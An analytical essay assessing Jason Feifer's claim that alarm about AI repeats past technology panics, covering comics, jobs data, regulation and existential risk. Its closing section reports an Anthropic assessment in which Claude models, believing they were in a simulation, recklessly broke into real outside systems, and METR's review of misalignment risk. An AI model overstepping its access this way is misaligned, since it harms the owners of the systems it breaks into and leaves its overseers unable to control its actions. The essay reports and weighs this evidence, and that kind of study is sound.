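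This is strong evidence against the claim that screens explain most of the differences in how teenagers feel, but weaker evidence that social media is harmless. The 0.4% is an average across all adolescents, so it could hide serious harm to a few, and it covers digital technology in general rather than social media alone. The surveys mostly relied on teenagers' own estimates of their use, which Orben herself regards as unreliable, and poor measurements can make a real link look smaller. Feifer had warned his listeners against treating a correlation as a cause, but in his book he treats this small correlation as proof that technology has an "insubstantial effect" on well-being.

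Later results are mixed. In 2022 Orben and colleagues reported that heavier use of social media predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. In 2025 Jason Nagata's group at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on nearly 12,000 American children and found that increases in a child's social media use came before increases in depressive symptoms rather than after them. Researchers at the University of Manchester then followed about 25,000 pupils and found that time spent on social media did not predict later anxiety or depression. In December 2025, while researchers still disagreed, Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms. The average links are generally small, but whether social media causes harm is still an open question.

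Orben told Feifer that if a study takes five years, scientists should look for the next likely worry and start collecting data before the public is alarmed. Feifer reports this fairly in his book, then turns it into advice that individuals keep a written record of things they expected to hate and ended up loving. Such a record would leave out the fears that proved justified, whereas Orben's proposal could find harm as well as rule it out. Her proposal also requires someone to take a possible danger seriously while there is still little evidence.

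### Comic books

Feifer illustrates the last phase of the cycle with the campaign against comic books, and presents Fredric Wertham as the scientist whose early findings were damaging. Wertham was a psychiatrist, though Feifer calls him a psychologist. He had worked for years in New York hospitals and helped open a low-cost clinic in Harlem, where he saw many troubled children. In April 1954 he told a Senate subcommittee that "comic books are an important contributing factor in many cases of juvenile delinquency". His book *Seduction of the Innocent* came out that spring.

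Feifer says that Senator Estes Kefauver, who wanted to be president, hyped the investigation and called Wertham as his star witness. Kefauver was the subcommittee's most famous member, but Robert Hendrickson of New Jersey chaired it at the time. Wertham wanted a law against selling crime comics to children, but the senators did not recommend one. In their 1955 report, they said most experts thought such comics were unlikely to turn a well-adjusted child into a delinquent, and they urged publishers to regulate themselves.

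The publishers had already done so in October 1954, when most of them, fearing new laws and boycotts, adopted the Comics Code, a set of rules for censoring their own work. The Code banned vampires and zombies, as well as the words "horror" and "terror" in titles. Stories could not create sympathy for criminals or disrespect for the police, and good had to triumph over evil. The Code had no legal force, but many wholesalers refused to carry comics without its seal. EC Comics, the best-known horror publisher, soon gave up its horror and crime titles. By one widely repeated count, the number of comic book titles fell from about 650 in 1954 to about 250 two years later, although competition from television also hurt sales.

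Feifer says that the Code "squelched the comic book industry for decades", which is true of comics for adults but overstates the effect on the industry as a whole. Superhero comics revived under the Code from the late 1950s. The Code's effects also don't fit well with Orben's cycle, in which the panic dies down and little changes. Orben writes that scientists played only a small part in the panic over comics. Parents, churches and local officials had been campaigning against comics, and in some towns burning them, since the 1940s.

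The Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library and information science at the University of Illinois, compared his case notes with his book and reported in 2012 that he had manipulated, exaggerated and fabricated evidence. In his discussion of Batman and homosexuality, for example, he had merged two young men into a single patient and left out that they were more interested in Tarzan and the Sub-Mariner. He had also played down other troubles in children's lives that might have explained their behaviour.

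Even if Wertham had reported his cases honestly, they could not have proved that comics caused delinquency. Around nine in ten American children read comics at the time, so most delinquents would have been comic readers whether or not comics had any effect. Wertham needed to compare similar children who read different amounts, or different kinds, of comics. Tilley's work discredited his evidence but did not test whether violent comics affected some children. Feifer adds that later studies found "massive benefits" from reading comics, including better literacy, but he names none of them. Even if comics improve children's reading, they could still harm them in other ways.

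Comics are nevertheless Feifer's best evidence that a false alarm can do lasting harm. Writers and artists lost work, and adult readers lost whole genres, because of evidence that nobody outside Wertham's office could check for more than 50 years. The last major publishers dropped the Code in 2011, a year before Tilley published her findings.

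## How Feifer applies the past cases to AI, and how well they fit

In a 2020 episode, about two years before ChatGPT appeared, Feifer took up Orben's advice to look for the next panic early and asked two guests what would alarm people in five to ten years. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, and Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors, both named AI first. Roose had spent that morning conducting mock interviews with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and worried about its use in elections. Diamandis compared the coming change to the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and slow companies to the dinosaurs.

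Feifer was fairly cautious at that point. He said that people would lose their jobs, that new ones might not come immediately, and that what he thought in 2020 had little bearing on 2030.

Feifer sounded surer after ChatGPT came out. He appeared on the podcast DataFramed in October 2023 and made his fullest case to Ben Angel, the host of Beyond Unstoppable (2024). That episode went online in January 2024, but they probably talked in 2023, because Angel describes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, in May 2023, as recent. Feifer made many of the same points in Everyday AI's *Use AI To Break Things with Entrepreneur Magazine's Jason Feifer* (2024) and again in July 2026, in Paychex's *Entrepreneur’s Jason Feifer*. By then he was calling AI "normal technology".

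### The argument

Feifer draws on most of his favourite cases in the Angel interview, and takes something different about AI from each.

| Past case | What Feifer infers about AI |
|---|---|
| Telegraph | New technology is always an experiment on the public, and release is the only way to learn what it does |
| Phonograph | ChatGPT is no more of a shock than recorded sound was |
| Sousa and the knitters | New work, which nobody can predict, follows the loss of old work |
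| Novels and bicycles | People underrate their own ability to adapt |
| Fredric Wertham | One alarmed expert can drown out a whole field |
| Comics Code | Fear of regulation can cripple an industry for decades |

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People greeted many earlier technologies with alarm.
2. The harm turned out far smaller than they predicted, because people adapted and new opportunities appeared.
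3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. Today's alarm about AI is therefore probably exaggerated, and people should work out how to use AI well instead of trying to stop it.

The alarms are well documented, but the record of what followed is more mixed than Feifer suggests. For example, he told Angel that the number of people learning instruments went "wildly up" after the phonograph, but the census figures don't support this. He offers the least argument for his claim that AI is like the older technologies. He said people can insist that this time is different, but he just doesn't think it is.

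### Jobs

Angel asked whether new jobs would outpace the loss of old ones in the next few years. Feifer replied that the question assumes the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so every automated task is a job lost for good. He compared it to the belief that immigrants take jobs from people already in a country. Immigrants also spend money, which creates work for others. He said automation likewise shifts jobs without reducing their number, because otherwise everyone would have been out of work since the Industrial Revolution.

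The fallacy is real, but Angel had asked about the next few years, and an economy can create enough work in the long run while leaving many people worse off for decades. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* gives the example of Engels' Pause, roughly three decades before the 1840s when British productivity and profits rose but wages and living standards did not. The comparison with immigration is also weak, because immigrants spend their wages and an AI system earns none. The savings from using AI go to its owners and their customers, and whether those savings create jobs depends on whether people or more AI systems supply what those customers buy next.

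Feifer's main illustration is the tractor. He says farm machines in the early 1800s gave Americans more time and money for leisure, and so the tractor led to professional baseball, which nobody could have foreseen. But the Cincinnati Red Stockings became the first openly professional team in 1869, and John Froelich didn't build the first successful petrol tractor until 1892. Feifer's general point still holds, though. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026), written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that most people worked on farms a century and a half ago, and that the loss of that work did not lead to widespread unemployment.

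Tractors permanently replaced most of the horses on American farms, which had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that machines might replace human workers too. Farmhands found other jobs because they could do things that machines couldn't, while horses had little to offer except muscle. Feifer's optimism depends on there always being work that people can do and machines can't.

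He believes they will. He told Angel that he thinks of himself as a storyteller rather than a writer, because software might take over some of the writing. In 2026 he gave a better reason, the history of the property website Redfin. Its founder meant to remove estate agents from house sales but ended up hiring many of them, because customers wanted a person they trusted in the largest transaction of their lives. This is good evidence that some demand for people will last even where software can do the task, but it doesn't show how many jobs that demand will support.

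Feifer's favourite AI story comes from a law firm's retreat in San Francisco, where the lawyers kept asking him about ChatGPT. Their chief executive told him privately that they charged by the hour and feared faster work would mean smaller bills. Feifer thought this was excellent news. He said that clients and lawyers both hate hourly billing and that firms keep it only because nothing has forced them to change. AI would "break a thing that was already broken", and a firm that could do the work at half the price could serve people who had never been able to afford a lawyer.

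So far hourly billing has held up better than junior lawyers' work. Thomson Reuters reports that a speaker at a 2025 legal technology conference called hourly billing possibly the worst billing system "except for all the others", and that clients who complained about it were still paying. In *Move over, “Death of the billable hour”*, Engelland (2026) reports that AI is undermining the traditional structure of firms, in which junior lawyers do large amounts of routine work. Clients are also taking more work in-house, and firms are trying AI simulations to train beginners who no longer learn on routine cases. AI may still make legal help cheaper for poorer clients, but that would not necessarily help the people who lost the junior jobs.

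The wider employment evidence is mixed too. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13%, relative to less exposed work, since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen the same decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. Both studies cover weaker systems than those now in use.

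American employers announced more than 1.1 million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI as a factor in about 55,000 of them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI will 'result in the great disemboweling of white-collar jobs'* (2026). This measure is rough because it misses companies that quietly stop hiring beginners. The United States added just 181,000 jobs that year, down from 1.46 million in 2024. Even McNerney (2026), in *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can’t let it happen*, acknowledges that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and interest rates. Newport, in *Who Asked For This?*, points out that journalists confidently blamed AI for the poor job market for graduates before new figures showed it recovering.

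None of this shows the mass unemployment that some people fear, so the evidence has not disproved Feifer's view yet. In 2026 he said he was not worried about job losses at all. But the payroll study gives some reason to worry about people starting their careers, and Feifer himself had told Angel that there would be "winners and losers" and that society should find its weakest parts and strengthen them.

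### Learning by trial and error

When Angel said that people felt like guinea pigs, Feifer answered that they always are. Nobody knew what would happen when Samuel Morse's telegraph carried messages faster than a horse, and the only way to find out was to let people use it. He made a similar point in 2026 by comparing AI to a microwave. People had decades to learn that a microwave is good for reheating pizza and bad for cooking steak, but they are still trying AI on everything to see what happens.

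Trial and error is a sensible way to learn when mistakes are small. Feifer mentioned learning from experience that an egg explodes in a microwave, and he was able to clean up and try something else. It works much less well if a single mistake could do very large or irreversible damage, which is why regulators require tests of new medicines and aircraft before the public uses them.

Feifer believes people fear such experiments because they think of themselves as fragile, and he offers COVID-19 as evidence that they aren't. He told Angel that there were riots and fierce political fights, but that society "all held" and the economy came back. He also cited the Black Death, which he said killed more than 60% of Europe, a figure at the top of historians' estimates. The medieval scholar Andrew Rabin had told him that lords afterward had to compete for the surviving serfs, who could demand payment,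 and Feifer traces the employment contract to this.

The plague is an odd precedent for AI. Workers gained from it because labour had become scarce, whereas people who fear for their jobs expect AI to make labour plentiful. The gains also went only to those who survived. Human societies are resilient, but a society can recover from a disaster that most people would have made great sacrifices to prevent.

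### Experts, motives and rules

Angel also pointed out that some of the people who had helped build AI were now warning about it. He named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to today's systems. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) recounts how Hinton left Google in 2023 and began campaigning to persuade governments, companies and the public of the danger.

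Feifer replied that this happens with every technology. He said that somebody involved in creating it changes their mind, and the media and Congress then give that one person more weight than an entire industry. His example was Wertham, but Wertham had no part in creating comics, and Feifer identifies nothing in Hinton's work comparable to Wertham's altered evidence. He also doesn't address Hinton's worry that AI systems may become more intelligent than people and that nobody knows how to keep them under control. Hinton was still saying in October 2026 that humankind would be "toast" unless it got on AI's side, according to Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*.

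Feifer also described the worried experts as a small part of the AI community, but a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues suggests they are not. They questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most of the researchers they approached did not reply, and worried ones may have been more likely to answer, but the responses still show concern among far more than a few researchers who changed their minds.

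Feifer's remaining argument about the experts is that some critics of AI have something to gain. Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for rules backed by both sincere moral campaigners and people who profit from them. Feifer explained that Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers liked it because a ban brought them customers. He thinks the critics of AI include sincere people, large companies that would welcome rules too burdensome for small rivals, and others who make money by frightening the public. He puts Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology in the last group but gives no evidence of what Harris earns from it.

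The concern about large companies is a good reason to read any proposed rule closely. Opponents of regulation also have interests, though a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that once advertised on Feifer's podcast, helped fund a political group in 2025 that campaigns against strict state AI laws. Feifer is hardly a spokesman for the firm. In 2026 he used it as an example of investors "throwing their money at AI" and said he would invest in the reaction against AI instead.

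Feifer asked Angel why members of Congress, whom he called "300-year-old men", should be smarter about AI than Altman. But Altman had asked a Senate committee in May 2023 to create a licensing agency for powerful AI. Feifer could answer that Altman was acting as a bootlegger, someone who supports regulation because he profits from it, but that would weaken the case for trusting Altman over Congress.

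Feifer also rejects a pause in AI development, because China would carry on and "define what AI does". Angel pointed out that the proposal came from AI experts, not the government. An open letter in March 2023 had asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Feifer said that no such pause existed, and the major laboratories had indeed not stopped. His objection is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but weaker against an agreement that includes China, which would be hard to reach and even harder to verify.

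Feifer allows that "smart regulation" could exist, and he favours one rule, which would require a label on anything AI produces. China has required such labels since September 2025. Labels can help readers who might mistake a machine's work for a person's, but they don't make AI systems easier to control or help workers who have lost their jobs. Feifer also likes the MIT economist David Autor's remark that AI is a "plastic" technology, which people can mould into the future they want. Laws are one of the main ways a society does that, so Autor's point supports more regulation than Feifer seems to want.

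### Warnings that came true

Feifer would need to know what share of past alarms were false to infer from history that a new one is probably false. He can't get that figure from his collection, because he and Anslow mostly looked for complaints that now seem absurd. They would have ended up with much the same collection even if half of all warnings about technology had been correct. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing cases in a way that favours one conclusion.

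Leaded petrol would never have met Feifer's early rule for choosing subjects. Researchers at General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, and the following year the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the wider harm would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States did not fully remove lead from road fuel until 1996, after researchers had linked even low exposure to reduced intelligence in children. Someone looking back after 20 years might easily have thought Henderson's warning was as mistaken as doctors' warnings about bicycles.

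Other warnings look like false alarms later because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, China joined a few years later, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes, which made agreement much easier than it would be for AI. But the case counts against the assumption that no one can restrain a technology worldwide.

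Roose had defended critics on similar grounds in the 2020 episode. He thought that years of complaints about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube would make the builders of later social networks consider hate speech much sooner. Feifer let him make the point but did not take account of it when he spoke to Angel.

Anslow, who started the collection, takes at least one fear about AI seriously. He remains hostile to most technology critics, and has discussed "Luddite populism" with Tracinski in *Luddite Populism*. But in *New Podcast*, McBride says an interview with Anslow is about "the only AI fear worth serious consideration", and leaves listeners to find out what it is. Once Anslow accepts one fear, AI's resemblance to coffee or the Walkman is no longer enough to dismiss the others, and he needs another way to tell which fears are sound. McBride's list of topics includes how to predict real technological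 risks more accurately.

### Loss of control

A prediction from history depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. Feifer's cases are about what technologies did to their users and to workers who competed with them, such as violinists who could lose work to the phonograph. Existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, is largely about what AI systems themselves might do, including making plans, which a phonograph could not do.

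Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this difference in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Developers shape AI systems more through training than by direct design, so a system may end up with drives that nobody intended. If so, past panics about entertainment and transport are a poor guide to AI. Historical cases are also limited as evidence because they could never include a correct prediction of human extinction.

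In the *Jason Feifer* episode of *Big Questions with Cal Fussman*, recorded around 2023, Feifer answered public fears by citing past panics, while Fussman wondered about "baby steps toward the end of humanity". Feifer's most direct reason for thinking the old cases apply is his 2026 claim that AI is normal technology and not "a weird alien force". He supports this claim by describing how slowly businesses adopt AI. For instance, the founder of the shopping company Fetch had to free his staff from their usual work for four days before they would experiment with it.

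That is useful evidence about offices, but weak evidence about what the most capable systems could do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust, and think people can keep control of it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. Researchers can test those claims, which would be a better basis for Feifer's view than the history of the bicycle.

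People who warn of catastrophe have to produce evidence too. The interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* said that AI safety researcher David Krueger's side of the debate must show that the outcome is "plausible rather than merely imaginable". Even if Feifer's analogy fails, that would not show that AI will escape human control.

Some of the relevant evidence now comes from how AI systems behave. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but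 it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Sceptics such as the AI veteran Jerry Kaplan read such incidents differently. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he discusses the limits of what they show and says he thinks the real risks lie elsewhere.

In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, which gives Feifer some support. But METR's main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and it had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training.
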